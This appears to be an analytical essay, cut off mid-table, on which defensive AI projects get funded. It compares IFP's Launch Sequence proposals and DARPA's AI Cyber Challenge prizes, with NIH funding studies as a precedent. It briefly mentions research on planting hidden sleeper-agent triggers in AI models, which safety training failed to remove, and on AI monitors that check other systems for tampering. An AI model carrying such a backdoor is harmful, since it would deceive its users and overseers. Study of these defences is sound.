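# Which defensive AI work gets funded: calls for proposals and public programs read as revealed rankings

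## What it means to read funding as a ranking

Defensive AI work aims to reduce harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it uses AI for protection, for example in programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. Other work, such as research on how to keep a capable model under its operators' control, aims to make AI systems themselves safer. Governments, charities and AI companies fund this work, many of them through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that describes the work a funder wants and invites applications.

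No funder can pay for everything, so each has to set priorities. Its stated ranking is the order it declares in its calls, lists and roadmaps. Outsiders can infer its revealed ranking, which may differ, from what it funded, continued or dropped. Six programs have enough of a public record to compare the two rankings: the Launch Sequence, a set of project proposals from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank; the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest from DARPA, the US military's research agency; the grant schemes of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship on AI for human reasoning; the calls of two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund; and the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of money for resilience to AI.

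### Why the market leaves gaps

Some defensive work needs no grant. A firm that sells security software has good reason to build AI that catches intruders, because its customers will pay for it. But someone who repairs a flaw in a free software library protects every bank and hospital that runs it, and cannot charge them for the repair. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, because one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and the provider cannot exclude anyone. Markets supply too little of such goods and give no price from which a government could infer their value, so a funder has to judge that value itself.

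The Institute for Progress (IFP) builds its program on this gap. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* starts from the worries that existing commercial incentives may deliver the benefits of AI too slowly and that industry has too little reason to deal with the risks. Its foreword, *Preparing for Launch* by Fist, Burga and Hwang, argues that AI does not automatically solve the most important problems first. In January 2026, IFP invited further proposals for things that "will not be built fast enough by default".

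Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concedes in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that markets will deliver most valuable applications not long after they become feasible. A funder might bring an obviously profitable tool forward by a few weeks or months, and a less profitable or less fashionable one by many months or even years. Forethought thinks even small gains can matter, because a defence is worth far more if it arrives before the matching danger than after it. So a funder can rank an area very high and still sensibly give it nothing, if it thinks companies will build the tools fast enough without its help.

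### Six categories, and AI as tool or object

Six categories are enough to sort most of this work:

- Cyber defence: finding and repairing flaws in ordinary software and networks, and detecting intrusions.
- Biological defence: screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, speeding up vaccines and treatments.
- Alignment and oversight research: getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and keeping people able to check and correct them.
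- Securing and verifying AI systems: guarding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that a thief could copy and run) and letting outsiders confirm what a developer or a data centre is doing.
- Epistemic and coordination tools: aids to judging what is true, such as fact-checking and forecasting systems, and aids to reaching and keeping agreements.
- Institutional and societal resilience: helping institutions and infrastructure withstand failures or misuse of AI.

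Some projects fit more than one category. A system that patches a water company's software could count as cyber defence or as resilience. Sorting projects by what they work on, rather than by who benefits, puts it under cyber defence. This rule settles most cases, but not all.

Across the six, projects also differ in whether AI is the tool or the object of the work. The patching system uses a model to defend something else, while most alignment research studies or secures AI itself. "AI security" can mean either, so a budget line with that name may mix a program that uses AI to defend hospitals with research on preventing the theft of model weights. In a few projects AI is both tool and object, as when someone uses a language model to automate alignment research.

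### Revealed preference

The idea of inferring priorities from spending comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases, without trying to measure satisfaction directly. If a shopper can afford either a basket of oranges or a basket of apples and takes the oranges, she reveals that she prefers them. If her tastes are stable, she should not take the apples on another day when she could still afford the oranges. Economists can test a record of purchases for this kind of consistency.

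Critics of inferring preferences from purchases point out that an observer sees what a shopper bought but seldom knows what else was available. Tastes also change, so a purchase reflects preferences at one moment. Both objections apply more strongly to grants. Funders rarely publish the pool of applications they chose from. The choice is made by a committee, often with legal limits on what it may fund, and its members and mandate can change between rounds.

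### The stages at which a program shows a preference

A funder's preferences first appear in the wording of its call, where it names areas, gives examples, and sometimes sets a budget for each. Naming an area commits no money, so a list without budgets is weak evidence of what the funder prefers. A budget fixed in advance is better evidence. Pledges, which are money promised for a purpose with no recipient yet, also belong at this stage. The size of a pledge alone doesn't show what the funder would give up to honour it.

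Applications mainly reflect how many people work in an area and how good they think their chances are. Applicants also tailor what they write to the call. For example, in 2016 Congress sharply raised Alzheimer's funding at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Some researchers then added references to the disease to barely related grants, according to Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*. A count of Alzheimer's applications from those years would overstate the amount of work on the disease.

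If a funder publishes its finalists, outsiders can see some of the proposals it chose the winners over. Few funders do this, and without the reviewers' scores, a rejection could mean that the work was a low priority or just that the proposal was bad.

Awards, meaning money assigned to named recipients, leave the best public record, and most comparisons use them. But that record omits the proposals that funders rejected. The size of an award also depends on what the work costs, so a funder may be equally enthusiastic about a large grant for laboratory equipment and a small one for software.

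Funders can cancel grants after awarding them, so a list of awards may not show what was actually paid. Mother Jones' *Trump's NIH Slashed Research on Chronic Diseases in 2025* (2026), citing a Senate committee's findings, reports that the NIH cut hundreds of grants for research on Alzheimer's, cancer, diabetes and heart disease over twelve months. A ranking based on the agency's list of awards would have missed these cuts, and so would have seemed consistent with the administration's promise to end the "chronic disease epidemic".

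Renewal is probably the most revealing stage, because by then the funder has seen results. The absence of a second grant is harder to interpret, because the project may have failed, finished, or found a paying customer. If another funder provides the follow-on money, that reveals the new funder's ranking, and perhaps only what the original funder hoped would happen.

### How one fund produces several orders

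Each stage of funding produces different numbers, which can rank the same areas differently. For example, an invented fund lists three areas in its call, with area C at the top. It makes 2 awards of £1 million each in area A, from 10 applicants, and 20 awards of £50,000 each in area B, from 300 applicants. Area C receives nothing. A year later, the fund renews five of the projects in B at £300,000 each and neither of the projects in A. Newspapers write mostly about C.

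| Measure | Area A | Area B | Area C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total money, first round | £2 million | £1 million | £0 | A |
| Number of awards | 2 | 20 | 0 | B |
| Money per award | £1 million | £50,000 | no awards | A |
| Success rate (awards divided by applications) | 20% | 6.7% | 0%, or undefined | A |
| Follow-on funding | £0 | £1.5 million | £0 | B |
| Attention (newspaper articles) | 3 | 10 | 25 | C |

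Each area ranks first on some measure, so a press officer for the fund could truthfully call A its largest commitment, B its most active field and C its headline priority.

Total money, the obvious first measure, depends on the date. After the renewals, B has received £2.5 million and A still has £2 million. The number of awards measures how widely the fund spread its money, but it also rises if the fund splits the same sum into smaller awards. Money per award comes closer to measuring how much the fund was willing to risk on one team, but it also depends on what that team's work costs.

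Success rates mislead people more than the other measures do. A low rate in a crowded field may reflect the call's popularity rather than the fund's preference. Applicants in A had three times the chance of applicants in B, but B drew thirty times as many applicants, and the fund picked ten times as many winners there. C's zero is no evidence of a preference if nobody applied, because the fund never faced the choice. If 40 people applied and all failed, the fund turned C down 40 times, but it may never publish the number of applicants.

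Attention is the easiest to measure, whether by counting articles, applications or places in the call. It should be measured separately from money because each can lead to more of the other.

### The precedent: medical research and the burden of disease

Medical researchers have been reading funders' spending this way for more than 25 years. In a study published in June 1999, Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared 1996 NIH funding for 29 diseases with six measures of the harm those diseases did in 1994. Bioprocess Online's *Funding Priorities Under Scrutiny* (1999) presented the study as a new contribution to an old dispute over research budgets. The study found that a disease's funding was unrelated to how many people had it or newly developed it, and only weakly related to deaths and years of life lost. The best predictor was the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which counts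 healthy years lost to early death or disability, but it accounted for only 39% of the variation in funding between diseases.

Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the exercise with 2006 funding and 2004 burden. In between, the Institute of Medicine had recommended, at the request of Congress, that the NIH give burden more weight. DALYs now explained 33% of the variation in funding, so the advice had no visible effect. Gillum and colleagues then turned spending into a ranking. They fitted a line through the 29 conditions to estimate what each would receive if funding followed burden, and subtracted that from what it did receive. AIDS received $2,474 million more than this estimate and depression $719 million less.

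Those gaps depend on the model used to estimate them. In the simple model, lung cancer was the fifth most underfunded condition, $364 million short. Gillum and colleagues also tried a model that included hospital stays and charges and assigned no money to a disease with no burden. In that model, lung cancer was the most underfunded condition, $1,358 million short, and perinatal conditions went from overfunded by $297 million to underfunded by $194 million. Among the measures of attention they tested, the revenue of a disease's charities alone accounted for 24% of the variation in funding, television coverage for 17% and newspaper coverage for 14%. DALYs and charity revenue together accounted for 41%.

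*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compared 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. Disease burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding. Funding in 2008 explained 88%, and once it was included in the model, burden added nothing statistically significant. Diseases whose burden grew did not in general see their funding grow (the correlation was 0.08). The great exception to funding following past funding was Alzheimer's and other dementias, which went from $530 million to $2,398 million while their share of the national burden stayed at about 1.8%. A ranking inferred from NIH funding in 2019 therefore largely reflects what the NIH preferred a decade or more earlier.

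Carter and Gevorkian report much weaker links. For 26 conditions in 2019, excluding HIV/AIDS as an outlier, none of their five measures of burden explained more than about 5% of funding. These results mostly don't contradict the others, because Carter and Gevorkian compared raw percentages, where a few enormous budgets dominate the result, while Gillum and colleagues and Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme values. The choice of burden measure matters just as much, and can make the same budget look well or badly matched to need. For cancers between 2013 and 2022, Targeted Oncology (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between federal funding and new cases, but only 0.36 between funding and deaths.

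The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) reviewed this literature and added its own comparison for 59 disease areas. Its committee found some misalignment, with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease underfunded in study after study. It also described the method's limits. Basic science serves many diseases, so it can't be assigned to any one of them. One year's burden is a poor guide for a disease whose burden will grow. The NIH is also one of several funders, so another funder may specialize in an area where the NIH spends little. The committee warned that lists of underfunded diseases vary with the data, the method and the values behind them.

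All of that applies to AI funding, which also lacks an equivalent of the DALY. There is no accepted figure for the expected harm from a stolen model or an engineered pathogen to compare funding with. The programs are also young, so there is little past funding to compare with the present. That leaves comparing the awards with priorities that somebody has written down.

### Forethought's stated priorities

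Forethought's March 2025 essay is a good candidate because it names specific applications and explains why it chose them. It groups nine examples into three clusters. The epistemic cluster contains forecasting tools, systems for fact-checking and collective judgement, and AI for philosophy. The coordination cluster contains automated negotiation, the verification or enforcement of treaties, and monitoring that reveals dangerous activity without exposing everything else. The last cluster addresses particular risks and contains automated AI safety research, better information security, and surveillance for pandemic pathogens. Forethought guesses that the highest-priority applications will fall within these clusters, calls the whole area undervalued, and suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on it. It also warns that coordination tools could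 help a small clique seize power, or commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them. Six of the nine examples fall under epistemic and coordination tools, one of the six categories. Biological defence, alignment research and the securing of AI systems get one each, general cyber defence is covered only as a by-product of information security, and societal resilience gets none. AI is the tool in all nine. Forethought doesn't rank the examples or say how to divide money among them, so a funder's awards can depart from its view only by leaving a whole cluster nearly empty.

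## The Launch Sequence: sixteen proposals and which of them found money

Forethought named applications without giving their costs. Five months later, in August 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published *The Launch Sequence*, which often gave costs for its priorities. IFP is a nonprofit that wants to speed up American science and technology. It also draws on differential technology development, the idea that protective technologies should arrive before the dangers they guard against, and on defensive accelerationism, which favours building defences quickly over giving anyone central control of a technology.

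IFP invited the authors, including Sella Nevo, who works on AI security at RAND, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The announcement, *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, listed fifteen of the proposals, and the sixteenth followed in September. Since nobody applied, there are no rejected proposals to compare with the chosen ones, and a field may be missing only because IFP didn't know whom to ask.

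To be included, a proposal had to describe something that America needs in order to prepare for advanced AI and that nobody will build fast enough by default. IFP writes in the foreword that the order in which technologies arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive. In cybersecurity, defenders can deploy a new AI capability about as quickly as attackers, so speeding up defence may be enough. Parts of biosecurity look harder to defend, because a pandemic can spread faster than anyone can roll out new vaccines or lamps that disinfect the air. There IFP also wants to restrict access, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. IFP also warns against starting too early. For example, proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better models could suddenly make it affordable.

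### Seven proposals for security and nine for science

The security half of the collection contains seven proposals:

- IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) would spend $2.4 billion over three years on AI that finds and fixes flaws in open-source code (software that anyone may use and modify), and on AI assistants that help hospitals and power plants apply the fixes.
- IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) would set up a nonprofit to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in a safer programming language, for about $100 million over five years.
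- In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, IFP asks for up to $100 million a year for a federal system that reads all the genetic material in samples from travellers, aircraft wastewater and clinics, so that AI can spot unknown pathogens.
- In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, IFP wants the government to develop ways of protecting AI systems from the most capable states. It gives no total, but expects full-scale secure data centres to need tens of billions of dollars.
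- IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* would create a federal AI Security Office with $250 million for a pilot, in which one team tests whether attackers could plant hidden triggers in AI models and another works on defences.
- Shafto, in *The Infinity Project*, wants AI to translate the whole of mathematics into a form that computers can check, within five years, partly to give cybersecurity firmer foundations.
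- Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, recommend a publicly backed research program on hardware that would let a developer prove that a model passed its safety tests, or a data centre prove that nobody had altered its workloads.

These budgets are a poor guide to what IFP thinks matters most. The $2.4 billion for Patchlight consists of $1 billion in grants for infrastructure tools and $1.4 billion for open-source security, which rises from $100 million for the rest of 2025 to $1 billion in 2027. IFP notes that the effort could shrink or grow and keep the same structure. Alpha-Omega, an existing initiative that does similar work, had been running on a few million dollars. The pathogen budget is much less flexible. IFP itemises $80 million of it: $44 million for nasal swabs at 20 airports, $10 million for aircraft wastewater at six, and $26 million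 for clinical samples that tested negative for known diseases. A year of Patchlight would cost eight times as much as a year of pathogen detection, mainly because there is far more code to search than airports to sample.

Patchlight and The Great Refactor belong under cyber defence, and pathogen detection under biological defence. Security Level 5, hardware verification and the sleeper-agent pilot concern securing AI systems. The pilot also overlaps with alignment research, because standard safety methods failed to remove sleeper-agent triggers in a 2024 experiment. The Infinity Project doesn't fit any of the six categories well. IFP counts it as security, but most of it is mathematics. No proposal was mainly about societal resilience or about epistemic or coordination tools, which dominate Forethought's list.

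The nine science proposals are mostly about getting the benefits of AI sooner. Three would supply data: a database of a million peptides for designing antibiotics, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of failed drugs, and a network for using data that AI developers cannot currently reach. Two would build scientific infrastructure: automated laboratories for testing new materials and a map of the connections in a mammal's brain. The other four would change how science works, through new kinds of funding for large AI projects (X-Labs), laboratories funded by block grants, automated replication of published studies, and a program of challenges and benchmarks. Only the brain map could reasonably be called defensive AI work, because it is also meant to teach researchers something about making AI robust.

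### The Great Refactor

Programmers working in C and C++ must manage memory themselves. If they forget to check the length of an incoming message, the program may read or overwrite memory it should not touch, which an attacker can exploit to steal data or take over the machine. *The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, cites estimates that such errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. One such error, the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, affected at least half a million servers and cost at least $500 million to clean up. The library that contained it was maintained by five core developers.

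Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors because its compiler checks how a program uses memory before the program runs. On Android, the share of vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76% to 24% over six years. Old code has been expensive to rewrite, because even a moderately sized C program would take several person-years of work by skilled Rust engineers, who are scarce and highly paid. Bradley and Sastry argue that AI now translates code so quickly that checking a translation takes longer than producing it.

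Free libraries are public goods, so Bradley and Sastry don't expect the market to pay for rewriting them. They propose giving the job to a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit with a single technical goal. They also considered another DARPA project and a new team inside government, but thought an independent body could more easily hire good people, take private money and change direction as AI improves.

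The organization would first pick libraries that many programs rely on, that few people maintain, and that have enough automated tests to show whether a translation behaves like the original. It would then translate them, check the results with software and human experts, and persuade maintainers and the distributors of Linux to adopt the new versions. The budget shows where Bradley and Sastry expect the difficulty to lie:

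| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, with benefits and taxes | $69.9 million |
| Grants to maintainers of open-source projects | $10 million |
| Rent, legal costs, travel and other overheads | $8.25 million |
| AI usage | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |
| Total | $98.15 million |

The proposed budget comes to about a dollar per line of code. Staff to check the translations and persuade users to adopt them account for 71% of it, and AI usage for 5%. The US government's proposed contribution is $100 million in the summary but $50–75 million in the detailed recommendations, with industry contributing 30–40% of the total.

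Bradley and Sastry estimate that all this would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million, that fixing one costs $3,000, and that 70% are memory errors. An average vulnerability would then cost $27,000, of which $24,000 is expected damage and $3,000 is the repair. To save $2 billion, the 100 million lines would have to contain about 74,000 memory errors, or one for every 1,350 lines. If attackers exploited only 0.25% of vulnerabilities, the saving would drop to about $1.1 billion. That is still eleven times the cost, so the work would save more than it costs even if the inputs were fairly far off. The case for it depends much more on the assumption that people will install the new versions.

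Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software, so a safer library won't protect systems where it hasn't been installed. They also accept that attackers would move to other methods, that automated tests might miss differences between the old code and the new, and that maintainers who don't know Rust may not want the translated code. Log4j, their best-known example of a neglected library, was written in Java, and its 2021 flaw was not a memory error, as they acknowledge in a footnote. It illustrates how few people maintain important code, but translating code into Rust to eliminate memory errors would not prevent flaws of that kind.

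Two projects in 2026 support the claim that AI greatly reduces the work of rewriting code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the conversion to Rust of Bun, a 535,496-line tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun's creator had expected a rewrite by hand to take a small team a full year. At that rate, 100 million lines would take about 187 team-years. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Ladybird web browser also used AI to move part of its code to Rust. Its lead developer chose what to convert and directed the work, starting with fairly self-contained components that had extensive tests, much as Bradley and Sastry recommend.

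Bun and Ladybird also weaken part of the argument for a grant, because their active developers wanted the change and made it without a national program. As translation gets cheaper, more projects will do the same, and the work that still needs a funder will increasingly be limited to libraries whose one or two volunteers have no time to review a translation.

### What the proposals received

In its January 2026 call for more proposals, IFP wrote that many of the sixteen had "gained real-world traction" and gave examples. The only evidence given below for the funding and draft laws is IFP's account, which has not been checked against the funders' records. IFP had an interest in showing donors and future authors that its proposals get results.

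The most impressive example is X-Labs, a proposal by Caleb Watney that IFP says inspired a bipartisan bill and a new billion-dollar program at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research. IFP printed an endorsement from Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF assistant director, with the collection, so at least one senior official there knew of the collection. That makes some influence plausible, but NSF might have created the program anyway. The money will go to laboratories that NSF selects, but IFP doesn't say over how many years NSF will spend it or how much NSF has awarded so far.

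Biotech's Lost Archive, the proposal about failed drugs, led to a philanthropic fund that launched on 22 January 2026, the day before the call. The fund will buy common technical documents, the files that companies submit to the FDA to get a drug approved. AI developers could use them to train models on failures as well as successes. The original proposal was to open up information held by the FDA. The fund will instead pay companies for their copies, which may be easier than getting an agency to release them. IFP doesn't give the size of the fund.

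Herbie Bradley received grants for The Great Refactor to explore founding a nonprofit that would eliminate memory errors in open-source code and critical infrastructure. IFP, which had published the proposal, was one of the funders. The amounts are unknown, but the grants' exploratory purpose suggests that they are small next to the $98 million budget. daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, a machine-written summary of a January 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, still lists finding the $100 million among the project's main challenges.

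Two proposals led to draft laws: the X-Labs bill and one that was being drafted for The Replication Engine, the proposal to automate the checking of scientific studies. A bill is weaker evidence of priority than a budget, because most bills never become law, and a law that authorizes a program usually brings no money until Congress passes a separate appropriation.

IFP's other examples are authors who "are continuing to build their solutions", mostly in jobs they already had. Patrick Shafto, who wrote The Infinity Project, is building mathematical tools at DARPA, and *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* (Shafto 2026) still lists him as a program manager there. Nevo continues to work on Security Level 5 at RAND. Work in that field was under way before IFP published the collection, since IST's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* describes a task force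 on Security Level 5 that already existed in March 2025. Simon Grimm, who wrote the pathogen proposal, is expanding sequencing at the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a project that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and other samples. NAO attributes its expansion partly to prices, which had fallen to under $1,000 per billion pairs of genetic reads, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. Some of this work has substantial funding, but none of it shows that the collection led anyone to provide money.

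| Proposal | Half of the collection | Money | Draft law | Authors continuing related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Labs | Science | $1 billion NSF program, which IFP says it inspired | Yes | |
| Biotech's Lost Archive | Science | Philanthropic fund, size not given | | |
| The Great Refactor | Security | Exploratory grants, size not given | | |
| The Replication Engine | Science | | In preparation | Institute for Replication |
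| Mapping the Brain for Alignment | Science | | | E11 Bio |
| Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI | Science | | | OpenMined |
| The Infinity Project | Security | | | DARPA |
| A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Security | | | RAND |
| Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics | Security | | | Nucleic Acid Observatory |

IFP reported nothing for the other seven. Three of these are security proposals: Operation Patchlight, Preventing AI Sleeper Agents and hardware-based verification. The funding requested for the first two totaled $2.65 billion. IFP was giving examples and may have left out smaller successes, but it is unlikely to have omitted a grant of that size.

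### Whether the money followed science

By IFP's account, the science proposals did far better than the security proposals. IFP credits the science proposals with a billion-dollar program, a philanthropic fund and two bills, and the security proposals with only one author's exploratory grants. This gap could suggest that funders care more about faster science than about defence, though it doesn't establish that.

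That conclusion depends almost entirely on X-Labs. Without it, one science proposal and one security proposal received money, in unpublished amounts. X-Labs is also hard to compare with the others because it concerns how the government funds research in general, and a laboratory funded this way could study vaccines, new materials or the security of AI models. NSF may have been able to adopt the idea by changing how it distributes money it already had, while the sleeper-agent proposal needed a new federal office and the pathogen proposal needed new spending at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The difference in results may therefore reflect how easily an agency could carry out each proposal.

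Science also got more of the attention. IFP sent a bound copy of the collection to all 535 offices in Congress, but also submitted the proposals to the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make scientific progress ten times faster by 2030. IFP printed endorsements from fourteen public figures, including a senator who said its proposals would help guide that project. Most of the endorsements praised faster science, and only one, from Kathleen Fisher, who then ran DARPA's information office, was mainly about making AI safe. If IFP took its proposals mostly to people who fund science, that would help explain why the science proposals were funded first.

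Other funders also paid for similar security work. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that in July 2025, a month before the collection appeared, DARPA awarded $5 million to a team from four universities to build tools that translate C into Rust. DARPA also funded automated patching through its AI Cyber Challenge. Prossimo's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) describes memory-safe software that the philanthropist Craig Newmark has supported since 2023. This software includes a new version of sudo, the program that grants administrator rights on Linux machines. The new version became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025. These projects share the aims of The Great Refactor, but IFP's account leaves them out because they arose independently.

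Work similar to The Infinity Project also received funding. EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) reports that the AI for Math Fund, an $18 million program, announced awards in October 2025, including one for software that translates mathematical papers into computer-checkable form. The University of Cambridge counts 29 awards of up to $1 million each. Nothing suggests that the fund was responding to Shafto's proposal. Its money counts as security funding if one accepts IFP's decision to file The Infinity Project under security, and as science funding otherwise.

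The Great Refactor is counterevidence, because it is the only one of the sixteen proposals that IFP says it gave a grant to itself. IFP had all the proposals available when it chose this one, which is closer to a real choice between alternatives than anything NSF did. But this is a single grant of unknown size, and Bradley may have received it because he was ready to start. The record supports only the narrower claim that the largest sum IFP can connect to its collection went towards changing how science gets funded, not a general preference for science.

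### The rolling call of 2026

On 23 January 2026, IFP opened The Launch Sequence to anyone. Applicants send a pitch of 200–400 words that describes a problem, explains why the market won't solve it soon enough, and sets out a concrete solution. If IFP likes the pitch, the author writes an outline and then a plan of under 2,000 words with help from IFP's staff and outside experts. IFP expects this to take 8–14 weeks. There is no deadline.

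IFP pays authors $10,000 when it publishes their plan. Someone with an idea but no time to develop it can earn $1,000 if IFP publishes another person's plan based on their pitch, provided IFP hadn't already thought of the idea. Referring a successful author also earns $1,000. These payments cover only the writing, so to get projects built, IFP introduces authors to philanthropic funders and helps them find someone to lead the work. It particularly wants pitches from people who would lead the project themselves.

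IFP wrote the 2025 proposals mainly for the US government, but the new plans may rely on philanthropy alone. It attributes the change to new money, including the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge, and says philanthropies and officials have been asking it where such money should go. Its five advisers include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the heads of two research funders, Tom Kalil of Renaissance Philanthropy and Fisher, who now runs the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. If funders take IFP's advice, its stated ranking will partly determine their revealed rankings, so agreement between them will be weak evidence that either is right.

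The call adds adapting institutions as a third area alongside science and security. This area covers the government's use of AI, ways for people to keep economic and political influence as AI takes over their work, and the epistemic and coordination tools that the 2025 collection lacked. IFP would like the volunteer-written context notes that some social networks attach to misleading posts to be available anywhere on the internet. It also suggests tools that trace where information came from, credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are, and AI agents that negotiate on behalf of individuals. It is wary of anything that would let one person, company or interest group decide what is true.

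The ideas under security are more specific than the 2025 proposals. For biological defence, IFP suggests a clearinghouse that would combine warning signs from AI companies and DNA suppliers when each sign is too weak to report to the police on its own. For alignment, it wants AI agents that monitor other AI systems for signs of tampering, and ways to tell whether those agents can be trusted. It lists secure computing clusters for running advanced AI under cyber defence, although their main purpose is to protect AI systems.

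The number of ideas on each list gives yet another ordering:

| Area | Proposals in 2025 | Ideas listed in the 2026 call | New plans by 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating science | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Strengthening security | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Adapting institutions | not an area | 9 | 0 |

IFP stresses that its lists are only illustrations, so the fifteen security ideas are weak evidence that it now puts security first. They do show that it had many security projects in mind. Five of the nine ideas for institutions are epistemic or coordination tools.

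IFP's collection page lists one new plan, The Deliverome Project, dated 27 May 2026. It is about getting precision medicines to the right cells in the body, a problem IFP named in its call. It appeared almost 18 weeks after the call opened, while IFP's upper estimate for a plan was 14 weeks. The lack of others after seven months could mean that IFP received few good pitches, or that it is vetting them more thoroughly, as it promised. Without knowing how many pitches arrived in each area, outsiders can't tell whether IFP turned down plans for security and institutions or is still working on them.

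## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: prize money for finding and fixing software flaws

DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ended in August 2025, the month IFP published its collection. It offered about $30 million in prizes to teams whose AI could find and repair flaws in open-source code without human help. Operation Patchlight would fund the same kind of software. Unlike The Great Refactor, the contest paid for repairing individual flaws in existing code.

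The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which wanted better protection for hospitals, became DARPA's partner in March 2024. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the agency committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the teams' tools into use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical help.

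Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that automatically finds and fixes software flaws. The system receives a project's source code, or a recent change to it, and searches for a flaw. It then produces a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Next it writes a patch, rebuilds the program, and checks that the same input no longer causes the failure and that the project's own tests still pass. DARPA's earlier contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016, used programs written for the event. AIxCC used real open-source projects in C and Java, and its teams could use large language models, which teams in the earlier contest didn't have.

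### From 42 teams to seven

Teams could enter through an open track or a small-business track, which also required a technical paper. The organisers accepted 42 submissions across both tracks, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from the nonprofit that later checked the real flaws the contest turned up. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) also count 42 competing teams in *SoK*, the first systematic study of the contest. DARPA (2024) wrote in its semifinal report that it received "nearly 40" systems. Some accounts give 90 entrants, which may include teams that registered but never submitted a system, but the origin of that figure is unclear.

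At the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA ran every system on the same altered versions of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. Between them the systems found 22 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 15. They also found one real bug, in the database engine SQLite. The seven best teams went through:

- Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities
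- Trail of Bits, a security firm in New York
- Theori, a group of AI researchers and security professionals in the United States and South Korea
- All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, led from Texas A&M University
- Shellphish, a group of academic hackers that began at UC Santa Barbara
- 42-b3yond-6ug, from five universities led by Northwestern
- Lacrosse, from the research firm SIFT

### The money by stage

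DARPA started paying before anyone had a working system to show. *20250808 aixcc recap* (lkmidas, 2025), a participant's history of the contest, dates the announcement of seven small-business winners to March 2024. Trail of Bits (2025), one of the seven, records a $1 million award from DARPA. If the other six received the same, this stage cost $7 million. That inference exactly fits the $29.5 million total that DARPA announced in 2024, once $2 million for each of the seven finalists and a combined $8.5 million for the top three in the final are added. Woeste gives a total of $30.5 million without a breakdown.

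| Stage | Recipients | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business awards, March 2024 | 7 teams, probably $1 million each | $7 million | 23% |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 7 teams, $2 million each | $14 million | 45% |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million | 28% |
| Integration into real software, after the final | up to $200,000 for each of 7 teams | $1.4 million | 5% |
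| Total | | $30.9 million | |

DARPA paid out about two-thirds of the prize money before the final. Much of it worked like a development grant, because finalists each had $2 million and a year to improve their systems. Trail of Bits collected $6 million over the three stages.

The $1.4 million for integration is the only prize explicitly for getting the technology adopted, and it makes up 4.5% of the total. DARPA and ARPA-H added it when they announced the winners. That share understates how much they cared about adoption, because teams had to agree to release their systems as open-source software to accept a semifinal prize and enter the final. $22.5 million of the prizes depended on that agreement. ARPA-H's $20 million also covers some help with adoption outside the prizes, but ARPA-H doesn't say how much.

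The AI companies' contribution was smaller and came as model credits. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, which would give each team $150,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues put the budget at $50,000 in model credits and $85,000 in cloud computing per team. Both credit figures may be right if the donations also covered a year of development and the lower figure applied only to the scored round. Model credits did not limit most teams, since five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model budget in that round.

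### What the points rewarded

Grant calls often leave their priorities vague, but a contest has to turn them into numbers before anyone competes. AIxCC's rules are thus a stated ranking with money attached, and they put repair well above discovery:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
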